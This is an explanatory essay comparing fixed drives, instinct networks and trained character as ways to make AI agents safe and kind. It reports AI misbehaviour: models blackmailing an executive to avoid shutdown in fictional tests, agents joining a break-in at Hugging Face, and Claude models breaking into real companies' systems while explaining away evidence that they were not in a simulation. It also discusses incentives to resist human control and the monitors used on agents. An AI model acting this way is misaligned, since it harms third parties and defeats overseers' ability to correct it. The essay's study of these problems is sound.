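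EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that Hinton asked in October whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can rewrite its own code. According to Balogh's summary in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), Hinton's answer is that a caring AI could switch off its care but wouldn't want to.

LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss AI in science in *Learning Abstractions*, where LeCun predicts that even if AI systems are better than people at solving problems, "we will still be their boss". He doesn't mention guardrails or instincts there, but he still wants AI to have a form of curiosity, like that of babies who throw their toys off a highchair to watch them fall.

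In November 2025 someone asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun, and he said "Not really". LeCun had a design, but it did not explain how to write the part that would make an AI kind.

### Nobody knows how to write the cost of unkindness

Byrnes, whose theory of the brain has much in common with LeCun's design, made this objection in detail. He started with the drives LeCun did name, including hunger, pain and curiosity. All three give an agent reasons to resist human control. A robot driven to avoid running out of power, for instance, has a reason to secure its own supply. Almost any aim has this effect, because an agent that stays switched on and has plenty of resources is more likely to achieve it. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

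Leaving out the troublesome drives wouldn't solve the problem. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a wish to design better solar cells gives it a reason to stay switched on. Treating the AI well wouldn't be enough either. Kindness works on most people because, besides hunger and pain, they have drives towards friendship and fairness, but a sociopath may return kindness only while there is something to gain.

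So the intrinsic cost would need a term for kindness. LeCun described this in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess what he meant. In Byrnes's reconstruction, people watch video from the robot's camera and score how well things are going for the humans in it. Engineers then train a network to predict those scores, freeze it, and add it to the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes doesn't think this would make an AI kind. He says it might strap people into beds and keep them on a heroin drip, and they would thank it. He doesn't say that an AI would definitely do this, and notes that he isn't trying to get heroin, however good it might feel. But he sees no strong reason to expect such an AI to avoid outcomes like this.

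Networks often misjudge situations unlike those in their training. In this design, the frozen score can be wrong about a new situation, and the critic can be wrong about how a new plan will score. Because the agent looks for plans with the best predicted scores, it in effect searches for these mistakes. Byrnes imagines an AI that likes watching films of happy people, starts editing them, and discovers that a strange texture pleases it more than any real happiness. Engineers could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans, but in its most obvious form this would also stop the agent from inventing or learning anything new.

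A reader suggested training the network to predict what a typical person would feel. Today's language models are much better at judging this than those of 2023, when Byrnes was writing, so engineers could now build a better score. The agent would still search for the score's mistakes, though there might be fewer.

A fixed drive for kindness may still be possible. Most people are kind to some extent, so some mechanism must produce kindness. Byrnes guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of code, or perhaps a few thousand, but nobody knows what those lines are. He tries to work out some of them in his theory of how people come to feel compassion and want admiration.

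Hinton's word "care" doesn't specify what to write either. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) points out that drug cartels care about their business as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its work. It also discusses the worry that powerful AI might look after people in a way that makes them passive, as parents do when they spoil a child. A designer would therefore have to specify what the AI should care about and how much it should leave people to do for themselves.

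### When the representation moves

Even a well-written cost could stop working as the agent learns. Another reader of Byrnes's critique asked how the intrinsic cost could stay the same when what it depends on keeps changing. In LeCun's slides, both parts of the cost take the agent's representation of the world as input, and the agent keeps learning that representation. An engineer, unlike the genome, can search a trained network for a concept, but the concept may move as the network learns more.

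Suppose the representation has two numbers, with a hurt person at (1, 0) and a broken vase at (0, 1). The fixed cost is 1 times the first number plus 0 times the second, so it is 1 for a hurt person and 0 for a broken vase. Further learning then rotates both concepts anticlockwise by the same angle, while the cost formula stays the same.

| Turn | Cost of a hurt person | Cost of a broken vase |
|---|---|---|
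| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 60° | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | −1 |

The middle column is the cosine of the angle. After a quarter turn, the penalty for hurting someone is zero and the penalty for breaking a vase is negative, so the agent now has a drive to break vases.

Training a network to predict the world doesn't prevent this. If all the concepts turn together, the learning parts can adjust to the turn, and the agent predicts as well as before. It can still recognise a hurt person, so tests of its abilities wouldn't detect the problem. The critic wouldn't help, because it learns to predict the intrinsic cost and would learn that hurting people doesn't raise it.

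Real representations have thousands of numbers, and a large network already trained on a lot of data may change only slightly with more training. The example shows how much damage a turn of a given size would do, but engineers would have to measure how far the concepts in a real agent turn.

### Keeping the cost attached to its object

Freezing perception as well would prevent the problem, but then the agent couldn't learn to see anything new. A compromise is to give the cost its own frozen copy of the perception network while the main copy keeps learning. Mammals have something similar in the mostly innate superior colliculus, which works alongside the visual cortex. However, the frozen copy might not recognise dangers that first appeared after it was made.

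Engineers could instead keep a set of examples with fixed labels, such as pictures of hurt and unhurt people, and refit the cost formula to them whenever the representation changed. After the quarter turn in the example, the refitted formula would multiply by 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, which would restore the original costs.

Balogh tested a strict version of this as an answer to Hinton. After each learning step, the method tries to fit a new readout that reproduces the old judgements by a clear margin and without very large weights. If it can't, it cancels the step.

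An invented example shows why the limit on weights matters. Suppose the network represents a harmless reply as 0.8 and a harmful one as 0.2, and the readout has to keep their scores at least 0.6 apart. A weight of 1 is enough. If further learning moves the replies to 0.51 and 0.49, the readout needs a weight of 30, and a small further change could then reverse which reply scores higher. With a weight limit of 10, the method would cancel that learning step.

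In the experiment, Balogh deliberately pushed harmless and harmful replies together in this way. The protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

In a companion experiment, people in a simulated world ask an agent for water and must get it within two steps, but the agent earns more by continuing its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned. If the agent continues its own task with two steps left, it harms nobody immediately, but it no longer has time to replace the water and serve it. The agent's measure of harm therefore has to include future harm, and under that measure the only action allowed in this situation is replacing the water.

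The agent's choice also depends on how it uses this measure. Suppose helping is worth 3 to the agent and has an acceptability of 1, while its own task has an acceptability of 0.2. If the agent multiplies value by acceptability, helping scores 3, and its own task wins once it is worth more than 15. Balogh's agent uses a veto instead. If at least one action has an acceptability of 0.5 or more, the agent discards all actions below 0.5 before comparing values, so no reward can make it choose a harmful one.

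LeCun's design adds its costs together, so each one is a penalty that other costs can outweigh, not a veto. If the kitchen robot had no way around the child and its critic predicted ten points of cost from complaints, it would go straight across. The guardrails he described in 2025 sound more like vetoes.

Balogh's guarantees apply to a tiny world in which the designer lists the possible harms in advance and 27 roles cover every situation. They also depend on nobody tampering with the veto or the rule for accepting learning steps. Balogh has no general result on whether the agent would choose to keep these protections, the question Hinton raised.

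### A network that takes over

A veto can only rule actions out. An *override network* is a fixed network that can also replace the learner's action with one of its own.

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, built one because reinforcement learning agents learn by trying things at random, which is dangerous near a cliff. Their agent has a policy network that learns during its lifetime and an instinct network that changes only through simulated evolution. Both receive the same sensor readings, and their outputs combine as follows:

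final action = *s* × policy's action + (1 − *s*) × instinct's action.

The instinct network sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy outputs a move of 0.1 to the right, towards a hazard, and the instinct outputs a move of 0.1 to the left. The agent then moves 0.08 to the right if *s* is 0.9, or 0.06 to the left if *s* is 0.2.

The agent started in the middle of a flat area with four danger zones. It had to reach one of four goals it couldn't see, using only its rewards to learn where to go. It lost 10 points for each step in a danger zone. Evolution selected the starting weights of both networks, but agents didn't pass on what they had learned. As in the Baldwin effect, selection favoured agents that could learn quickly and safely.

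| Agent | Distance score (closer to 0 is better) | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Untrained policy, no instinct | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved policy after losing its instinct | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Untrained policy with evolved instinct | −13.7 | 33.4 |

These are averages over 20 repetitions. Evolution could make an agent safe without an instinct network, but that agent usually failed to get near its goals. An agent with both networks was safe and much better at the task.

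The last row is the most relevant to whether instincts can be separate parts. Grbic and Risi say the instinct network can steer an untrained policy away from hazards, but 33.4 violations is a poor result. The instinct had evolved alongside one particular policy and apparently relied on how that policy behaved. Although it was fixed and separate from the learner, engineers couldn't expect it to work with a different one.

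Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, addressed this by letting the instinct network see what the policy was about to do. They also replaced evolution with a cheaper method. First a policy learned a task with no hazards. Then they froze it, added hazards, and trained the instinct network to prevent collisions, with the reward

(1 − *Hh*) × *m* × *r* × *D*.

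Here *m* plays the same role as *s* in the earlier rule, *r* is the agent's progress towards the goal, and *h* is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise. *H* is 100 and *D* is 15. When the agent is safe and making progress, the instinct gets the most reward by leaving the policy alone. During a collision the bracket becomes −99, so the same progress brings a heavy penalty.

Taken literally, the formula gives a large reward when the agent collides while moving away from the goal, because *r* is then negative too and the two negatives multiply to a positive. This may seldom have happened, since the policy was already good at heading for the goal, but the flaw shows how easy it is to make a mistake in even a simple drive.

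They then froze the instinct network and paired it with untrained policies on new tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulations from OpenAI. In a button-pressing task, agents with the instinct network had a median of 608 collisions over a whole training run, or roughly one for every hundred attempts. Agents without it collided far more often, including some that had practised avoiding hazards beforehand. The agents with the instinct network did about as well at the tasks, although they were slightly slower at pressing buttons and hazards sometimes seem to have boxed them in.

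This instinct network comes much closer to being a module, since it worked with learners that were not part of its training. However, the agent had separate sensors for hazards, and all the hazards looked alike, so nobody had to find the concept of a hazard inside a learned representation.

Both papers are old by AI standards, and their agents are dots on a plane, but fixed or external checks on a learner are now common in systems that do real work. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) mentions that OpenAI monitors long-running agents and can pause them, and that DeepMind puts supervisors and other controls around its agents. An instinct network could do more than pause an agent, because it can supply a safe action. That would matter for a car on a motorway, where stopping can be dangerous. Grbic and Risi planned to test their 2021 network in a driving simulator next.

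### An artificial id

Shkolnikov proposes a drive that is separate from the reasoning but can adapt. An *artificial id* would decide whether an agent should continue what it is doing, stop or switch to something else. A language model, which Shkolnikov calls the ego, would work out how to carry out that decision. The names come from Freud, but the proposal doesn't depend on his theories.

The experiment tests only whether a useful drive can develop in something too simple to reason. A very small program, the controller, steers a simulated bacterium around a dish. In two of the three worlds, the controller has 20 adjustable numbers. Each controller has a limited lifetime, and its clock runs twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over its bacterium. Controllers that stay near food last longer and so leave more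 copies. They never receive a reward and have no access to their own clocks.

Each run had 2,048 lineages and lasted 100 lifetimes, and Shkolnikov repeated every condition three times. The main measure was *occupancy*, the share of time the population spent near food.

In the second world, the bacterium had only outdated information about where the food was, so it needed its local sensors. Occupancy began at 0.034 and reached 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 in the three runs. The best constant push without sensors reached 0.405, and Shkolnikov's hand-written steering program reached 0.674.

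The first world was easier, because a guidance signal already pushed the bacterium towards the food. Shkolnikov expected the controllers to learn to steer, but they learned to push backwards all the time. This kept the bacterium too slow to change its heading, and it stopped just inside the feeding zone. A hand-written steering program did better, so selection had favoured a method that was easy to find over a more effective one.

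In the third world, Shkolnikov waited until the controllers had learned to steer and then swapped the left and right signals from the food sensor. This is like rotating a concept by 180 degrees while the readout stays fixed. Frozen populations, which could no longer change, steered away from the food, and their occupancy fell below 1%. Populations that could still evolve recovered to above 0.405 in all three runs. When Shkolnikov instead moved the food to a different source, the evolving populations reached 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715, while the frozen ones reached 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198.

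These results suggest a risk in LeCun's design, because a frozen part can start doing the opposite of its job when its input changes. But the backward push shows that an adaptive drive develops in whatever direction helps it persist. Shkolnikov says this could erode good behaviour if breaking a rule helped the system persist, though the experiment didn't test that. The proposal therefore places hard constraints, and the agent's authority to act, outside the id, where adaptation can't change them.

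Whether the controllers count as drives is debatable. Shkolnikov stresses that nobody gave them a goal, but concedes that the food rule acts as a selection criterion. That rule stayed the same while the controllers learned to satisfy it, so it works like an animal's built-in drive, and the controllers are more like what the animal learns.

The evidence is also very limited. The experiments used one simulated body and only three runs per condition, and no controller had to carry anything over from one task to another. Shkolnikov hasn't connected an id to a language model, so the full architecture remains untested.

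### Drives written from a conversation

In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) derive a robot's drives from its user's request. A language model talks to the user until the user confirms that it has understood the request. A second model breaks the request into *missions*, such as having the red apple on the right side of the table, and gives each one a weight. For each mission, a third model writes a formula whose value is zero when the robot has achieved the mission and grows the further the robot is from achieving it. These formulas are the drives, and the robot learns for itself how to reduce their values.

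If *x* is the red apple's position from left to right, the drive for that mission is the larger of 0 and 0.5 − *x*. The drive is 0.2 when the apple is at 0.3 and zero when it is at 0.6. Another drive is zero only while the robot is holding the red apple, so it rises again as soon as the robot puts the apple down. The robot can't satisfy every drive at once, and later steps get larger weights to keep the steps in order.

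The test requests were deliberately vague, such as "Place the apples where they belong". An expert then checked whether the missions and drives would achieve what the user wanted. The system did very well at sorting coloured cylinders into baskets, but it produced invalid drives in 6 of 15 cases when it had to stack cylinders by size. Most failures began with a description that was still ambiguous. Repeated runs on an ambiguous description often produced different drives, while runs on a clear one produced essentially the same drives. The robot could therefore ask another question when the drives differed between runs.

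Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also tried the whole system on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, or press a green button if the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently needed only three or four steps, close to the minimum.

People can read these drives and correct them, which they can't easily do with a frozen network that scores video. For instance, the apple formula would apparently also reach zero if the robot knocked the apple off the right-hand edge of the table, and anyone who noticed could add a condition to prevent that.

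The drives also don't depend on a learned representation that might change, because the robot's sensors already measure the apple's position as a number. But no sensor measures whether a person feels respected. If someone asked this robot to be kind, the system might produce a formula for something easier to measure, or give its message for requests beyond the robot's abilities, "It is impossible to achieve your purpose with this robot".

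## AI designs that teach goals to a single learning system

No sensor measures kindness, but a language model has learned a great deal about it from text. Engineers could use that knowledge to train the whole network to be kind, instead of giving it a separate drive. If the integrated view is right and also applies to machines, they would have to do it this way, because any separate drive would end up mixed with everything else in the network.

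AI companies already do much of this. Their reasons are mostly practical, and the methods could work even if the integrated view is wrong about people.

### Writing down a character

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and says that the text plays "a crucial role" in training. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails and put less emphasis on judging each situation. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, note that OpenAI trains its models to follow a similar document, the Model Spec.

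Model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, leave many questions unsettled. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between principles. They found thousands of cases where the principles in a document contradicted each other or could be read in several ways. Models from different companies also ranked the principles differently. When the text doesn't settle a question, the answer depends on what the network has learned.

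### Training the character in

Companies don't publish their full methods, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version. They gave three small models each of 11 characters, some of them pleasant and one secretly malicious, in four steps:

1. They wrote about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A teacher model answered a set of questions while following these statements, and the small model answered the same questions without them.
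3. They trained the small model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
4. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those too.

The researchers repeatedly asked each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, and a judge model identified the choice. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three learned the loving character. The models also became less inclined towards opposite traits, such as arrogance, although the statements concentrated on the desired ones. A supporter of the integrated view would expect this, because changing one part of a character also changed others.

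The fourth step made the character harder to dislodge. In one test, the original model gave the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then tried to recognise the character, with 1 as a perfect score. For one model, the classifier scored 0.95 after all four steps and 0.79 after only the first three.

Most of the characters tested had little effect on the models' knowledge. The malicious character was the exception, lowering one model's score on a broad exam from 67.4 to 53.9. But giving subtly wrong answers is part of that character, so the lower score may not reflect a loss of knowledge.

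### Explaining the reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its own models and those of other companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads that an executive is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened largely because nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats. In their view, when the model could act for itself, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about bad AI.

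Training a model on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptations much like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about their *own* ethical dilemmas worked just as well, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

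Another method, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories involved blackmail. The network had apparently learned something general enough to apply in a new setting, unlike a fixed list of forbidden acts.

However, the character was partly tied to the name Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. Later models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. These models' behavior depended on a cue, as it did for the models that misbehaved only when a question mentioned fishing.

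### Starting during pretraining

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Companies have usually taught values afterwards, in *post-training*. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching them earlier helps. The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion word pieces. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations.

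The researchers then gave the models questions with one good option and one bad one. One question asked whether the model would design its successor to follow the developers' goals or its own. Some questions came from articles and others from textbooks.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
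| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on normal text may have had only a weak tendency towards good behaviour. The last model's tendency was strong, and it had not just memorised answers, because the invented documents covered only the situations in the article questions.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on normal text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the model trained on normal text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a clearer concept of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

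When models saw the good documents during pretraining made little difference. After post-training, models made bad choices 13.2% of the time if the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they appeared only in the final 1%, which took about a tenth as many documents. The documents lowered average scores on tests of ability by two to four points. They also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training leads to bad behavior more broadly.

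### Whether taught values last

A mouse presumably still runs from a growing shadow after learning to navigate a maze. If taught values work like instincts, they should also survive unrelated learning.

Some goals taught to a single learning system don't survive later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, while a model trained on questions and answers scored 40%. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also report that the effect survived later training, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The comparison between the two formats is also uneven, because the documents contained 27 times as much relevant text.

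The effects of Tice and colleagues' training may have lasted longer because they used more text. Even their shortest training used about a hundred times as much text as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's, and its effect persisted after post-training on about four billion word pieces.

Some values survive further training better than others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that had learned, among other things, to favour America and to like cheese, and then went through reinforcement learning. When the new training opposed neither preference, the liking for cheese stayed between 90.0% and 99.7%, but the preference for America ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. Perhaps ordinary training involves countries more than cheese. After training on standard coding tasks, the preference for America was 77.0% in models whose rules were grounded in values and 59.5% in models that had only been assigned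 rules. This fits Anthropic's finding that giving models reasons helps.

Training can also teach values by accident. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on example conversations strongly shapes a model's values, even when the examples are only meant to teach it to follow instructions. Two sets of these examples produced different values, and later training on people's preferences between answers changed those values very little.

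Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and ethical examples lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models kept improving. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents and examples. They say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

In these designs, the closest thing to an instinct may be what a model learns in pretraining. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models resisted later training and drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining. Similarly, mice fled from the disc again when researchers silenced the cells that suppressed their escape. But the language model's older tendency is also learned, and nobody has shown that it is stored in a separate part of the model.

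### Good behaviour within bounds

The engineer Ali Minai thinks that no amount of training will make a generally intelligent agent perfectly safe. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes requiring only that almost everyone the agent affects find its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. People expect no more from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

Minai argues that a useful robot waiter has to handle situations nobody foresaw, so it needs autonomy, imagination, its own motivation and the ability to keep learning. But such a robot can also invent harmful plans, and continued learning could erase its "factory settings" for good behaviour. He concludes that designers have to give up some safety for usefulness.

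That seems right about guarantees, but it doesn't show how large the remaining risk has to be. The human standard may also be too lenient for machines. Suppose a million agents each make 100 decisions a day that affect someone, and 99.99% are acceptable. That still leaves 10,000 unacceptable decisions a day, and if the agents are copies, many could make the same mistake at once. Minai accepts that people may be no more able to restrain much cleverer agents than chimpanzees are to restrain people.

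He compares current practice to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would rather teach values in stages, as parents do, starting with simple lessons that keep limiting the agent's choices as its abilities grow. Values would then be part of its perception, motives and planning, and violating them would become mentally intolerable. The finding that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones counts somewhat against this. However, even the late documents came before post-training, and none of the models learned in stages as a child does.

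Minai only partly supports the integrated view. He thinks general agents need built-in drives, including self-preservation, and he would allow some unchangeable safety features. His proposed agent would resemble an animal with instincts and a careful upbringing.

### Complex goals from simple ones

The psychologist Mark Muraven also starts with built-in motives. In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (Muraven, 2017), he argues that adults' complicated goals grow out of a few simple ones present in infancy. For example, the wish to feel competent makes a baby explore and later makes an adult take up a hobby.

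New goals could form as compromises between old ones. A baby wants to be close to its mother but also wants to crawl away and explore. If her smile from across the room comes to reassure the baby as much as her touch, it can explore and still feel close to her, and it may begin to seek smiles for their own sake. Praise and good exam results might later reassure the child in the same way.

Muraven wants artificial agents to have many independent goals that compete for control. An agent would switch goals when it had satisfied the current one, got stuck, or suppressed the others for too long. This competition would make the agent less efficient, but it would prevent any single goal from taking over and reduce the damage from a badly specified one. However, it would also weaken good goals. Muraven would allow some rules to override everything else, but warns that an agent overtrained never to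 hurt anyone might refuse to give an injection.

He expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably cause the system to fail catastrophically, because later goals would have developed from it. That would make the agent's goals stable but mistakes very hard to correct. Each agent might also need its own safety tests, since no two would develop identically. The paper describes no experiment with such an agent.

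### Learning rules from the people who reward them

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model mathematically how an agent could learn rules from people and later lose them. They begin with an OpenAI evaluation in summer 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. They don't claim to know why the agents did it, but ask what happens to agents when a setting rewards only finishing the task.

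In their model, each copy of an agent either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct. Each round, the environment rewards the same choice for all copies, and only the copies that made that choice are copied again. Suppose doing the task is rewarded 80% of the time. If every copy does the task, none survive the first time following the rule is rewarded. The number of copies grows fastest in the long run if 80% do the task and 20% follow the rule.

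An agent can learn these proportions by counting. If a situation has come up *n* times and people rewarded the task *k* times, the share of copies that do the task is

(1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*).

The ones and twos are a starting assumption that sets the share at one half before any experience. Suppose the task is to send someone a confidential document, and people have rewarded only refusal on 100 occasions. Then the share that sends it is 1/102, or about 1%. If the agent moves to a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, the share after *n* more occasions is (1 + *n*) / (102 + *n*), which reaches one half when *n* is 100.

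| Occasions on which people rewarded the rule | Opposite rewards until half the copies break it | Opposite rewards until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column assumes that someone checks one copy on each occasion. After *N* lessons from people, each opposite reward raises the chance of a violation by about 1/*N*, so over *n* occasions the chances add up to roughly *n*²/(2*N*). Because these small risks accumulate, a hundred times as many lessons delay the first violation only about tenfold. If someone checks 100 copies on each occasion, a first violation is likely after about four occasions, even with 1,000 lessons.

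These figures are also for an agent that never forgets. In experiments, a small neural network that kept training on its whole history broke rules 12% of the time after 21 opposite rewards per situation. Similar networks trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four. Mixing old examples into new training may therefore protect taught values, though Brennan and colleagues haven't tested this on a language model.

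A valuable enough task can outweigh the costs that LeCun's design adds up. Learned rules have an advantage here, because the counting agent responds only to how often people reward the task. Raising the task's value doesn't make the agent more likely to do it.

A complete ban would be safer if people never want the task done, because the counting agent always has some chance of breaking the rule. But a ban can't adapt if it is mistaken. In the model, if people want the task done 5% of the time, a family of agents with the ban lasts only 20 occasions on average.

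Socialization also teaches whatever people reward, good or bad. If 5% of rewards go to breaking a rule, the best-adapted family breaks it 5% of the time. The model leaves out both the option of asking what someone wants and agents that deceive the people judging them.

### What a single learner gains and loses

The strongest argument for teaching values to the whole network is that those values can then draw on everything the network has learned. A model that has learned to give ethical advice can recognise blackmail in a story, whereas a formula for an apple's position doesn't help a system respond to a crying child. A supporter of separate drives can reply that a drive may also use learned concepts, as a chick's urge to follow does once the chick has learned to recognise a hen. But nobody knows how to build such a drive for kindness, while training on documents and examples already works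 to some extent.

The main disadvantage of a single learning system is that no separate part contains the goal. Someone who finds a mistake in the apple formula can correct it without changing anything else. Engineers who train a whole network have to judge its goals mostly from its behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm. Shared weights aren't completely opaque, since OpenAI's researchers found a "toxic persona" feature and improved a model's conduct by turning it down, but finding everything an agent wants is much harder than finding one source of bad behaviour.

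Engineers also can't freeze the goal while the rest of the network learns. They can freeze the whole network, as companies normally do when they release a model, and test each new version before it replaces the old one. This works as long as people control the training. An agent that learned continuously on its own would need to keep practising its old lessons, and someone would have to check that it still followed them.

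## Whether a fixed instinct keeps an agent's goals stable

Engineers could build a drive that never changes and still find, a year later, that their agent behaves quite differently. At least four other things can change around the drive:

- The environment can change. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, climate change has put the two out of step, and the caribou still migrate by the calendar.
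- The agent's beliefs can change, or can be wrong from the start. In 2026, Anthropic told Claude models in cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Some of them broke into real companies' systems while working on their assigned task.
- The agent's learned goals can change. Someone who takes up religious fasting still gets hungry but now has a reason not to eat.
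- The agent can gain access to the drive itself. Drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1 can help people with addictions, partly by making the addictive substance less rewarding. Hundreds of the cell groups that respond to this hormone are in the steering subsystem. A person who takes such a drug is using something they have learned to turn down a built-in signal.

The Claude incidents show that a fixed drive offers little protection against a false belief. A model with an unshakeable aversion to harming real companies might still attack one it believed was part of an exercise. TechSpot reports that one model scanned roughly 9,000 online targets and got into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise. Only its belief had changed, since its task was still the same. Anthropic also found that models had explained away evidence that their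 surroundings were real, so their pursuit of the task may have influenced their beliefs.

### Drives that outlast their purpose

The caribou's goal is completely stable, and that stability gets them into trouble. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes the human taste for calorie-dense food in the same way. Sweetness was once a fairly good sign of nourishing food, and people still find it rewarding now that factories can supply sugar with little else in it. The goal has stayed stable, since people still want what their ancestors wanted, but the drive is failing by evolution's standard because it no longer helps them much and may do harm.

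Contraception leaves sexual desire alone and prevents only the result for which the desire evolved. It therefore doesn't prove that humans can defeat their instincts, although people sometimes cite it as proof. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that people tend to care more about things like food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Many people do want children, but hardly anyone wants the largest possible number. Evolution selected for descendants through drives towards things that usually led to them.

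Fasting and celibacy are different because they leave the drive itself unsatisfied. A hunger striker feels hungry, at least at first, and refuses food for a cause that no gene could specify. On the mixed view, hunger is one signal among several, and it is outweighed by a learned goal that other drives, such as the desire for admiration, may have helped to build. A supporter of the integrated view could reply that whether the striker eats depends as much on political beliefs as on hunger. That is true of the behaviour, but the hunger is still there, separate from the decision to ignore it, so the instinct seems to be working normally in someone who has other aims.

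Most human drives therefore act like the costs in LeCun's design, which a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh. Breathing is an exception. People can hold their breath for a while, but normally not until they suffocate, because the brainstem takes over, much as Grbic and Risi's instinct network does. Few drives seem to override other goals this way, perhaps because an animal that could never put off a meal to escape a predator wouldn't live long.

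### The agent that ran past the coin

The delivery robot that went to red doors was an invented example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in new surroundings keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it in experiments.

One experiment used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

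Success rates alone can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The original agent had a policy and a critic, and the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just in front of the wall, but the agent, following its policy, went through the wall all 114 times it got there. One fixed reward had produced two different wrong goals in the same agent.

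More varied training helped. The problem shrank sharply when the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere in the level.

### Where goal misgeneralisation stands now

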